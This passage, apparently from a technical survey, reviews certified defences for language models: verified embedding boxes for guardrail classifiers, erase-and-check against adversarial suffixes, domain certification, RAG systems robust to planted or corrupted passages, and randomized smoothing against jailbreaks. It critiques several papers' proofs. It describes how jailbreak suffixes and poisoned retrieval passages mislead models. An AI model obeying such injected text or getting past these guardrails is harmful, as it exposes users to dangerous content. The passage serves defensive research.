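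The shares of sentences inside the regions need some caution because they appear to count all the regions, including those for which the proof failed. In a later experiment that counted only verified boxes, the reported shares were 70.6% of altered medical queries and 21.65% of altered robot questions. But the test sentences appear to be the same ones used to draw the boxes, since the totals match exactly (15,530 for the medical set). A box contains every sentence it was drawn around, so these shares would mostly reflect how many boxes passed verification. In both experiments, the sentences were also rewordings of questions in the training data, which is an easier test than questions on new subjects.

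### The gap between a region and its sentences

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region and the sentences it is meant to represent. Part of the gap is that almost every point in a box corresponds to no sentence. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, explain mathematically why this happens in generative models. Prompts can be listed one after another, so they produce only a countable set of internal vectors, while the space of vectors is continuous. A proof over a box can therefore fail because of a vector that no text produces.

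A box can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. In one of their examples, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about being a machine. If the embedding of this sentence lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. A filter that catches sensitive questions would then refuse unnecessarily. If the box was supposed to hold only safe sentences, a dangerous one could be verified as safe.

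Such errors were rare in their tests. At most 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes contained a sentence from the other class, and none of the 989 medical boxes did. One such sentence was "You a liar", a shortened form of "Are you a liar". The quality of the altered sentences is a bigger concern. Two annotators checked a sample of robot questions rephrased by a language model and judged that only 78% and 70% clearly kept the original label. So some boxes were probably drawn partly around sentences that did not belong in them.

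A verified box guarantees that any sentence whose embedding lies inside it gets the certified label. But checking whether a new sentence lies inside requires running the encoder, and running the small classifier on the resulting embedding then takes almost no extra compute and gives the label directly. The certificate is therefore only informative about sentences that nobody has run yet, and its value depends on how many of them will fall inside the box.

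Verification problems made with this method entered the annual competition for neural network verifiers in 2024, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes them. The competition compares how well verifiers handle the boxes but doesn't evaluate the boxes themselves.

### The worst corner of a guardrail classifier

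Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, took the approach to its limit by verifying only the last step of the network. They studied guardrail classifiers, which screen the text going into or out of a language model and flag harmful content. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, a transformer turns the whole text into a single vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and the last step computes a score between 0 and 1:

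$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Since $\sigma$ increases with $z$, the score is lowest at the point in the box where $w \cdot x + b$ is smallest, and the interval rule for a linear layer finds that point. If the box allows $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$, the worst corner $x^*$ has $x^*_i = l_i$ where $w_i \ge 0$ and $x^*_i = u_i$ where $w_i < 0$.

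If $f(x^*) > \tau$, the classifier flags every vector in the box. Otherwise $x^*$ is a counterexample. The answer is exact because the proof applies the interval rule only once.

Suppose three harmful prompts have the vectors (0.6, 0.1), (0.75, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.5), with $w = (3, -2)$, $b = -1$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Their scores are about 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67, so the classifier flags them all. The upright box around them is [0.6, 0.9] by [0.1, 0.5]. The score is lowest at the corner with the smallest first coordinate and the largest second, (0.6, 0.5), where the sum is $1.8 - 1.0 - 1 = -0.2$ and the score is about 0.45. This is below $\tau$, so the proof fails. But the three points lie on a straight line, so a box rotated to run along it shrinks to a segment. The lowest score on that segment is about 0.65, so the proof succeeds. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes for this reason, and rotate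 $w$ in the same way so that the scores don't change.

### Counterexamples with and without a prompt

They built the boxes from 10,000 exchanges that the ToxiGen dataset labels as toxic, first with one box around all of them and then with a separate box for each cluster of similar vectors. They also tried two thresholds, both based on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges. One balances missed harmful exchanges against false alarms, and the other, called pessimistic, is the lowest score of any harmful exchange.

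The verifier found a counterexample in every configuration, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds. The paper reports only one result per configuration, so when a configuration had several boxes, at least one must have failed, but the others may have passed. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers gives a strict guarantee over the harmful region.

This conclusion is correct, but for the single boxes it did not need a proof. Some of the exchanges used to build the boxes scored far below the thresholds, as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. A box that contains a misclassified vector cannot pass, so running the classifier on the 10,000 exchanges would have revealed the same failures. Kezins and colleagues cite these low scores as evidence that the counterexamples are not merely a product of the boxes' shape. The scores show that the classifiers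 miss some known toxic exchanges, but not that the worst corner, which combines extreme values from different exchanges, corresponds to any text.

Kezins and colleagues say that it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn a counterexample back into a prompt, because a single vector compresses the whole text. That reason is doubtful for GPT-2 and Llama, because *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models of this type, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. A vector that came from a prompt therefore identifies that prompt in principle, although the paper gives no efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector alone. Recovery is practical when the vectors at every position are available. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used these vectors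 to recover 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2.

A better explanation is that probably no prompt maps to the worst corner, for the reason Mishra and colleagues give. The failure could still be harmful because the score changes gradually. If the corner lies below the threshold, nearby vectors do too, and an attacker needs only a harmful prompt whose vector lands in that part of the box. Neither the corner calculation nor the argument about countable prompts establishes whether such a prompt exists.

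### Harmful prompts outside the boxes

A successful proof would have covered only the certified box, and new harmful prompts may fall outside it. To test this, Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 harmful exchanges and checked how many of the 100 they had held back fell inside. For Llama, the single box contained 23%, and the separate boxes contained at most 28%. Even if every Llama box had passed, the certificate would have left out more than 70% of new toxic exchanges from the same dataset. The single GPT-2 box contained 83%, but it also contained a large share of the harmless exchanges, which a guardrail should let through.

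They attribute the low Llama figure to the larger model spreading harmful texts over a wide area, and also mention that points are hard to enclose in many dimensions. The number of dimensions alone could explain much of the low figure. A new vector is inside the box only if it falls within the range of the old vectors in every coordinate, and with 9,900 old vectors the chance of falling outside in any one coordinate is about 1 in 5,000. If the coordinates were independent, the chance of staying inside would be about 86% with the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2 model, but only 44% with Llama's 4,096. Fitting the rotation to the old vectors can lower the figure further, because it makes the box tightest around those particular points.

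Kezins and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The certificates do not cover types of harm missing from the construction set, such as help with weapons or self-harm. The proof also leaves out the transformer that produces the vectors, so it cannot show how a small change to the text would affect those vectors.

Their second method replaces the boxes with a probability distribution. They fit a mixture of $K$ bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the harmful vectors, with weights $\pi_c$, means $\mu_c$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_c$. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so within component $c$ the sum $w \cdot x + b$ has mean $m_c = w \cdot \mu_c + b$ and standard deviation $s_c = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_c w}$. The score exceeds $\tau$ when this sum exceeds $t = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$. The share of the mixture that scores above the threshold is therefore exactly

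$$P = \sum_{c} \pi_c \, \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_c - t}{s_c}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The table compares this share, which they call certified coverage, with the share of the 100 harmful test exchanges that each classifier actually flagged.

| Classifier | Optimal threshold | Coverage at optimal threshold | Flagged at optimal threshold | Coverage at pessimistic threshold |
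|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 100% |

Kezins and colleagues read the 55% as a large safety gap in BERT, but BERT flagged 86 of the 100 test exchanges, about as many as GPT-2, which has a coverage of 90%. The Llama figures are even harder to reconcile. Both of its thresholds equal the lowest score among the 100 harmful test exchanges. If only 80% of such exchanges really scored above 0.80, the chance that a random sample of 100 would all score at least that high is about two in ten billion. More likely, the fitted distribution does not match the real one. The spread of the scores depends on correlations between coordinates, which Kezins and colleagues had to ignore for Llama because estimating them all takes far more than 10,000 examples.

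The formula is exact for the fitted mixture, but the result is not a statistical certificate over prompts. It has no confidence level to account for errors in the fit, and it applies to vectors drawn from the mixture rather than to texts that people write.

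## Guarantees from a filter or wrapper around the model

A developer who wants a guarantee about texts rather than vectors can add a simple component around the model instead of proving anything about the network itself. The component may check the prompt, reject some responses or combine several of them, and it is designed so that the guaranteed property holds. The proof then takes a few lines of counting or probability and applies to a model of any size. The certificate covers the combined system, but the model inside it is still as easy to mislead as before.

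### Erasing what an attacker may have added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defence against strings that attackers add to a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training. The method uses a safety filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or safe. In the simplest case, the attacker may add up to $d$ tokens at the end. The system runs the filter on the prompt as received, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

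Let $P$ be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let $\alpha$ be any string of at most $d$ tokens. The proof has three steps:

1. Given $P + \alpha$, the system checks every version with 0 to $d$ tokens erased from the end.
2. Since $\alpha$ has at most $d$ tokens, one of these versions is exactly $P$.
3. The filter flags $P$, so the system rejects $P + \alpha$.

The argument doesn't depend on the content of $\alpha$, on how the attacker found it, or on how the filter works. Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks.

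Additions elsewhere in the prompt require more. If the attacker may insert one unbroken block, the system has to erase every possible block, which for a received prompt of 30 tokens and blocks of up to three means 88 checks. If the attacker may scatter three tokens anywhere, the system has to try every selection of up to three tokens:

$$\binom{30}{0} + \binom{30}{1} + \binom{30}{2} + \binom{30}{3} = 1 + 30 + 435 + 4{,}060 = 4{,}526$$

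With six scattered tokens the number rises to 768,212.

The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. It is the same for every $d$ and every pattern of insertion, so measuring it requires no attacks. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to reply "harmful" or "not harmful", caught 92%. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on 400 of the requests, caught all of the remaining 120. With only 120 test prompts, the true rate could still be as low as about 97.5%, at 95% confidence, and this bound applies only to requests like those in AdvBench.

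Much of this result is due to the wrapper. Without it, 20-token suffixes optimised against DistilBERT made the model label every harmful test prompt as safe. But the guarantee covers only additions to a prompt $P$. A reworded request is a new $P$, so whether the system catches it depends on the filter's own ability.

### False alarms and running time

Each additional check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With Llama 2 as the filter, the system accepted 97% of harmless prompts when erasing up to 20 tokens from the end. Its accuracy dropped so quickly for blocks inserted anywhere that Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT did better, probably because they had also trained it on shortened harmless prompts. The table gives its results on 120 harmless prompts and its running times on one A100 graphics processor.

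| Where the attacker may add tokens | Maximum erased | Harmless prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

These times are for short prompts, averaging about 14 tokens. With six scattered tokens, a 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions to check, less than a hundredth of the number for a 30-token prompt.

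The harmless prompts were also easy. ChatGPT wrote them, and they include requests to describe the life of Marie Curie or explain supply and demand, which stay harmless however many words are removed. But some harmless prompts become harmful when words are removed. If the filter flags "how to make a bomb", the system must also reject "how to make a bomb shelter", which only adds a word. A better filter can't fix this, because the guarantee requires the rejection. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic could therefore be well above 2%.

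The design protects only against making a harmful prompt look harmless. An attacker could still make a harmless prompt look harmful, but Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody gains from having their own harmless request refused. A single flagged version can therefore be enough to label the whole prompt harmful. A smoothed model, such as SmoothLLM, instead follows the majority of its altered copies. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over their filter's shortened versions could not certify against suffixes longer than $d/2$.

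Users who don't need a proof can cut most of the running time by checking only a random sample of the shortened versions. A 30% sample still caught over 90% of the prompts with optimised suffixes, in under 0.03 seconds each. The sample would include the exact original prompt only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged a version with a few tokens too many or too few.

### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

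Erase-and-check needs a limit on what the attacker adds. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* removes this limit and bounds the probability of off-topic responses for every possible prompt. The paper considers a company that deploys a general model for one purpose, such as answering health questions, and doesn't want users to be able to get advice on tax fraud from it. The aim is to make off-topic responses provably unlikely rather than impossible, because a model under plain sampling gives every response some probability.

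The method, VALID, uses two models. The large model $L$ reads the prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$. A much smaller guide model $G$, trained only on text about the intended subject, gives the response a probability $G(y)$ without seeing the prompt. If $y$ has $N$ tokens, the system returns it only when

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

The developer chooses $k$, which sets how much more probable a response may be under $L$ than under $G$, per token. If a response exceeds this limit, the wrapper draws another, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer.

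The bound follows from the acceptance rule. If $y$ fails the test, the system never returns it. If $y$ passes, then $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. Each of the $T$ draws produces $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, so the probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the whole system returns $y$ satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \;\le\; T \cdot L(y \mid x) \;\le\; T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the attacker has no influence over the bound.

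Suppose responses are ten tokens long, with $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, so the system returns a response only if $L$ gives each token, on average, at most four times the probability that $G$ does. Suppose also that $L$ gives every token a probability of 0.1. If $G$ gives a health answer 0.05 per token, the ratio is 2 and the system returns it. If $G$ gives an off-topic answer 0.01 per token, the ratio is 10 and the system rejects it. A prompt that makes the off-topic answer more likely under $L$ only raises the ratio, so the attacker must find one that lowers its probability to at most 0.04 per token. The system then returns that answer with a probability of at most $0.04^{10}$, or about one in a hundred trillion.

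### One response or all of them

The bound applies to one exact string of tokens, but someone who wants advice on tax fraud will accept many different wordings. Adding up the bounds for all off-topic responses of $N$ tokens gives $T \cdot 2^{kN}$ times the probability that $G$ itself would write such a response. In the example, $2^{kN}$ is about a million, so the total is a useful bound only if $G$ writes off-topic responses less than once in a million times. For 100 tokens, the factor is about $10^{60}$.

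Because the sum is impractical to calculate, the researchers instead certify the largest bound over a finite list of off-topic responses. They suggest that a service with ten requests per second, whose operator tolerates one response from the list per year, needs a bound $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$. That is right for a list with one entry, but with a thousand entries the guaranteed limit on responses per year is a thousand times weaker.

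The main experiment used Llama-3-8B for medical questions, with a guide of 184 million parameters trained on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. The off-topic responses came from a general reading-comprehension dataset. With $k$ set so that the system rejected 10% of genuine medical answers, 95% of the off-topic responses had bounds below $10^{-10}$. The same held for systems restricted to Shakespeare and to computing news.

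Any particular long text has a tiny probability under any model, so bounds this small do not by themselves show that the certificate is strong. A fairer measure compares the bound with the probability that $L$ gives the same response after an ordinary question. On the off-topic dataset, the median bound was 24 orders of magnitude lower than this probability. On off-topic responses that Llama had written itself, the median improvement was 33 orders of magnitude, but for a tenth of them the bound was at least $10^8$ times higher than the ordinary probability. For those responses the certificate rules out very little, although an attack might have raised their probability further without it.

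Tighter bounds lead to more refusals. Achieving a bound of $10^{-5}$ for every response on the off-topic list meant rejecting 15% of medical answers. On the PubMedQA benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$. This score counts a question as correct only if the model picks the right option and the system would also accept the dataset's written answer, so it does not directly measure the answers users would receive. Allowing five draws instead of one roughly halved the wrongful rejections over much of the range of $k$ and made the bound only five times weaker. At temperatures near zero, however, extra draws would just repeat the rejected response.

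$G$ does not take the prompt as input, so it cannot check whether a response fits the question. "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns, but a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. The paper also warns that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical chatbot with a strong certificate can therefore still give dangerous medical advice.

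### Answering from each passage separately

Many chatbots search the web or a document store and add what they find to the prompt, a practice called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can publish a page may then be able to get text into the prompt. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that a corrupted passage can affect only the answer drawn from it.

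For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose it retrieves $k$ passages and an attacker plants $k'$ of them, which push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked genuine ones. The top $k - k'$ genuine passages remain and vote as before. The attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up, so the answer cannot change if

$$\text{votes for the winner} - \text{votes for the runner-up} > k'$$

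If one of ten passages is planted, nine genuine votes remain. A 6 to 3 result among them is safe, but the planted passage can turn a 5 to 4 result into a tie. If the attacker can rewrite existing passages instead, each rewritten passage can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead among the original $k$ votes must exceed $2k'$.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts a keyword at most once per answer, and discards those whose count is below a threshold. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without the passages. Suppose the threshold is 2, one passage is corrupt, and "Everest" appears in six genuine answers, "Nepal" in one and "Fuji" in none. "Everest" always survives, and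 "Fuji" never does because its count can reach only 1. The attacker can change only whether "Nepal" survives, so the certification program runs the model on both possible sets of keywords and checks that both responses are correct. If the attacker can decide the survival of more than 15 keywords, there are too many combinations to check, and the program issues no certificate.

A second version adds up, at each step, the next-token probabilities that the model gives after reading each passage. No probability exceeds 1, so $k'$ corrupt passages can change the gap between two tokens by at most $k'$, and a token that leads by more than $k'$ stays in front. For longer texts, when the lead is small, the system uses the token that the model would choose without any passages. The certification program follows both branches wherever the attacker could control which one the system takes.

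Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset with ten passages, one of them corrupt. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-2-7B:

| Questions | How RobustRAG combines answers | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Vote | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 61 | 64 | 34 |
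| RealtimeQA, short answers | Token probabilities | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | Token probabilities | 57 | 53 | 36 |

These certificates hold for any text in the planted passage, but the test of correctness is lenient. A response counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so "Everest, or possibly Fuji" would pass if the reference answer were "Everest".

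The certified figures may be much lower than the system's true robustness. With Mistral-7B, the certified accuracy of the keyword version on RealtimeQA was 38%, but its accuracy under two kinds of attack was 72%. The same attacks reduced the accuracy of ordinary RAG to 5% and 16%. The keyword version's accuracy against the best possible attack is between 38% and 72%.

The separation slightly reduces the quality of short answers and has a larger effect on longer texts. In a biography-writing task, another language model scored Llama's texts at 71.8 out of 100 with ordinary RAG and 62.2 with the keyword version, which had a certified score of 46.4. The version based on token probabilities scored 70.6 when tuned for quality. Its certified score of 38.8 is only an estimate, because in some cases the researchers checked a random sample of the possible responses, which may have missed the worst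 one.

Questions that require facts from several passages are a more basic problem, since no single passage contains the answer. Putting passages into groups of three improved ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because it left fewer independent answers. Answering took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as with ordinary RAG. The certificates hold only when the attacker controls few of the results, and none remain when five of the ten passages are corrupt. The certification program also needs clean passages and the correct answer, so a developer can use it to measure the system on a test set, but a user with a new question gets no certificate for the reply.

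### Choosing which passages to trust

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object that keywords and summed probabilities lose too much information for complex answers. They also start with one answer per document, but use these answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The language model then receives all the selected documents together.

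If the contradiction detector made no mistakes, genuine documents would all agree, and each malicious one would contradict every genuine one. The largest consistent set would then be exactly the genuine documents, as long as fewer than half of all the documents were malicious.

For an imperfect detector, their theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents be malicious and that the detector's error rates stay within certain limits. With 20 documents, four of them malicious, the detector may report a false contradiction between genuine answers at most about 3% of the time, and if it does so that often, it may miss at most about 16% of real contradictions. The detector they used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests used other texts and three possible labels, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give little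 reason to think that the detector meets the limits. The theorem also holds only when the number of documents is "large enough", and Shen and colleagues note that current systems retrieve at most 20.

The assumption about contradictions carries a further risk, because a malicious document that produces an ordinary answer on its own would pass the check and its full text would reach the final prompt. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack has to produce a different answer to achieve anything. This argument is reasonable for false facts, but less certain for hidden instructions that could take effect only when the model reads the documents together. RobustRAG doesn't need the assumption, because its final step never puts the text of the passages in a shared prompt.

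In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use embeddings instead of the separate answers, which they consider too computationally demanding. Their system forms every combination of $n$ passages, searches for the smallest region that contains more than half of the combinations' embeddings, and builds the model's input from the combination at its centre. The proof requires most combinations to be free of corrupt passages. If two of ten passages are corrupt, this condition holds for pairs, since 28 of the 45 are clean, but not for triples, since only 56 of the 120 are.

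Tan and colleagues certify a limit on how far the corrupt passages can move the selected embedding, which does not guarantee a correct answer. On one dataset with a fifth of the passages poisoned, they report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate, but both figures are measurements against particular attacks. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also bases its certificate on a geometric consensus, and includes RobustRAG among its comparisons.

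## Guarantees from averaging over random changes to the prompt

Randomized smoothing is another wrapper that can be used with a model of any size. The system randomly changes many copies of the prompt, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes only a few words, many of the random copies are the same as they would have been without the attack, so the vote can shift only a little. The proof consists of calculating the largest possible shift and checking that the same answer would still win.

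Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard version for images in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. If one of two labels wins a share $p$ of the votes, the result provably stays the same for any change to the image smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, 2025). With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a share of 90%, this limit is about 0.64. Words can't be blurred by a small amount, so the versions for text hide or replace whole words.

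### Hiding most of the words

Take a text of $h$ words. For each copy, the system keeps $k$ words chosen at random and replaces the others with a mask symbol. Now suppose an attacker changes $d$ of the $h$ words. If none of the changed words is among the $k$ that the system keeps, the masked copy is identical to the one it would have made from the original text, and the classifier gives it the same label. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ ways to choose the words to keep, and $\binom{h-d}{k}$ of them avoid every changed word. The vote share of any label can therefore shift by at most

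$$\Delta_d = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

This is the core of the proof in *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). With two labels, the winning label stays the same if its share minus $\Delta_d$ is above one half. With more labels, the runner-up may gain everything the winner loses, so the winner's lead must exceed $2\Delta_d$.

If the system keeps 5 words of a 50-word text, changing one word can shift a label's share of the votes by at most 0.10, changing two by at most 0.19, and changing three by at most 0.28. If "positive" has at least 75% of the votes, its share after two changes is at least $0.75 - 0.19 = 0.56$, so the certificate covers any two changed words. It doesn't cover three, because the share could then be as low as 0.47, which is below half.

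There are 2,118,760 ways to keep 5 of 50 words, so the system runs the classifier on a random sample of the shortened copies. If the classifier labels 780 of 1,000 copies "positive", the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, gives 95% confidence that the true share is above 0.75. The resulting certificate covers every way of changing two words, but there is a small chance that an unlucky sample made it wrong.

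The proof uses no information about the classifier, so the method is black-box. As with other wrappers, the certificate covers only the whole system. It does not apply if a developer saves time by running the classifier once on the full text.

The earliest methods for text differ in how they alter the words. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with a random choice from its list of synonyms. If two synonyms each have ten replacements and share eight of them, swapping one synonym for the other leaves 80% of the copies unaffected, so the vote shifts by at most 0.2. RanMASK (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) masks random words, an idea borrowed from a method that hides random pixels in an image. Its guarantee covers replacement by any word, not only by synonyms. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that the two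 proofs have the same structure, because each altered copy is either equally likely to come from both texts or possible from only one of them.

### Accuracy against radius

Masking with a majority vote certifies nothing unless it hides more than half of the words, but the classifier needs enough visible words to give the right label. If the system keeps half of the words, one changed word appears in half of the copies and could reduce even a unanimous vote to 50%. Keeping 5 words out of 50 allows a certificate for at most six changed words, even when every copy gives the same label.

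Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, tried to ease this conflict by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from partial prompts. Their system always keeps the operator's instructions and the chat template, and hides random tokens of the user's message by stopping the model from attending to them. Unlike deletion, this leaves the remaining tokens in their original positions. The vote is between refusing and complying.

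The table shows how accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changes with the share of tokens kept. It also compares the radii Cheng and colleagues report, measured in changed tokens, with the largest radii their proof allows.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Median radius reported | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
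| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |

The discrepancy comes from an algebraic error. Let $\rho$ be the share of copies that contain no changed token. The proof shows that the winner's lead must exceed $2(1-\rho)$, as derived above, but the theorem and the certification program use $1-2\rho$. At the recommended setting of 70%, one changed token appears in 70% of the copies, so a model that reacts to it could change 70% of the votes. The correct condition then requires a lead of more than 1.4, but a lead can't exceed 1.

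The reported radii are therefore not valid certificates. The attack tests and accuracy figures don't depend on the theorem, so they are unaffected. In the attack tests, the system reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak method from 84.2% to 1.2%. A valid certificate against up to six changed tokens would require hiding 90% of the message, which cuts MMLU accuracy to 34.2%, when guessing would give about 25%.

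### Filling the gaps

Masking also damages grammar, which makes the remaining words harder to classify. SelfDenoise (2024) has the language model fill in the masked words before it classifies the text. CluCERT first uses a language model to shorten the text to its most important words. It replaces the slow filling-in step with a synonym lookup, then sorts the altered copies into clusters by meaning and counts only the votes in the largest cluster.

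Wang and colleagues tested the three methods with GPT-3.5 on film-review sentences (SST-2), news topics (AG-News) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), using 2,000 examples from each. They applied the same shortening step to all three methods. The table gives the average number of changed words that each method certified.

| Method | SST-2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
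| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

To compute these radii, Wang and colleagues multiply $\Delta_d$ by a factor $\gamma$, because a changed word doesn't always change the vote of a copy that contains it. They approximate $\gamma$ by the winner's vote share, which assumes that the copies containing changed words vote like all the others. In the example with 50 words, this reduces the shift for three changed words from 0.28 to 0.21, so the certificate would cover all three.

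But an attacker chooses words that affect the votes. A classifier might vote "positive" on every copy that contains any of three particular words, and on 65.5% of the other copies, giving "positive" 75% of the votes overall. If the attacker replaces those three words with others that always produce a "negative" vote, the "positive" share falls to 47% and the label changes, although the certificate ruled this out.

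The other additions weaken the argument further. The proof assumes that an attack doesn't alter a copy in which all the changed words are hidden, but the synonym chosen for a hidden word depends on that word. The proof also bounds the vote over all the copies rather than over the largest cluster, and an attack may change which copies are in that cluster. And the radius counts changes to the shortened text, while editing the original may affect which words are kept when it is shortened. CluCERT did perform better in attack tests. On AG-News with the model Vicuna, one common attack succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT, compared with 47.1% against RanMASK.

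### From labels to written answers

A vote requires several copies to produce the same answer, which is rare when a model writes freely because it can word one answer in many ways. There are $V^L$ possible responses of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, and if every string counted as a separate candidate, nearly all of them would get one vote or none. RobustRAG handles this problem by counting keywords.

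Seferis and colleagues solve this with an oracle that sorts responses into a few classes, such as "harmful" and "harmless", or the commands that a robot accepts, such as opening its gripper. For general questions, another language model compares each new response with the earlier ones and adds a vote to the first that means the same. The system returns the response with the most votes. When the classes are "harmful" and "harmless", the smoothed system outputs only a label, not an answer to the request, though the certificate can show that a model would keep refusing it.

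The oracle also makes mistakes. Suppose it misclassifies a share $\epsilon$ of the responses in each of two classes. If the true share of one class is $p$, the oracle reports

$$q = p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

If the reported share is 80% and the error rate is 10%, the true share is 87.5%. Seferis and colleagues conclude that any error rate below one half is harmless, because the true majority is then at least as large as the reported one.

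That conclusion depends on equal error rates in both directions. If an oracle misses 20% of harmful responses but never flags a harmless one, a true harmless share of 45% appears as 56%, so the majority is wrong. Safety judges may well have unequal error rates, so a sound certificate needs a separate limit on each rate. The certificates in this work also cover only changes to an image that accompanies the prompt, not to the text.

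### SmoothLLM and its assumption

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used voting to defend against jailbreaks that append an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. They had found that randomly changing 10% of the string's characters could bring the attack's success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt and alters a fixed share of the characters in each, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or overwriting one unbroken block. A judge program classifies the model's response to each copy, and the system returns a response whose classification matches the majority.

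The certificate assumes that the attack string is "$k$-unstable", which means that the attack fails if at least $k$ of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. Take a prompt of $m$ characters, of which $a$ belong to the attack string, and let the system replace $r$ characters at random. The attack survives in a copy only if fewer than $k$ of the replaced characters lie in the attack string. Ignoring the small chance that a replacement equals the original character, the probability that one copy defeats the attack is therefore

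$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{m}{r}} \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{a}{j}\binom{m-a}{r-j}$$

and the probability that at least half of the $N$ copies do so is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

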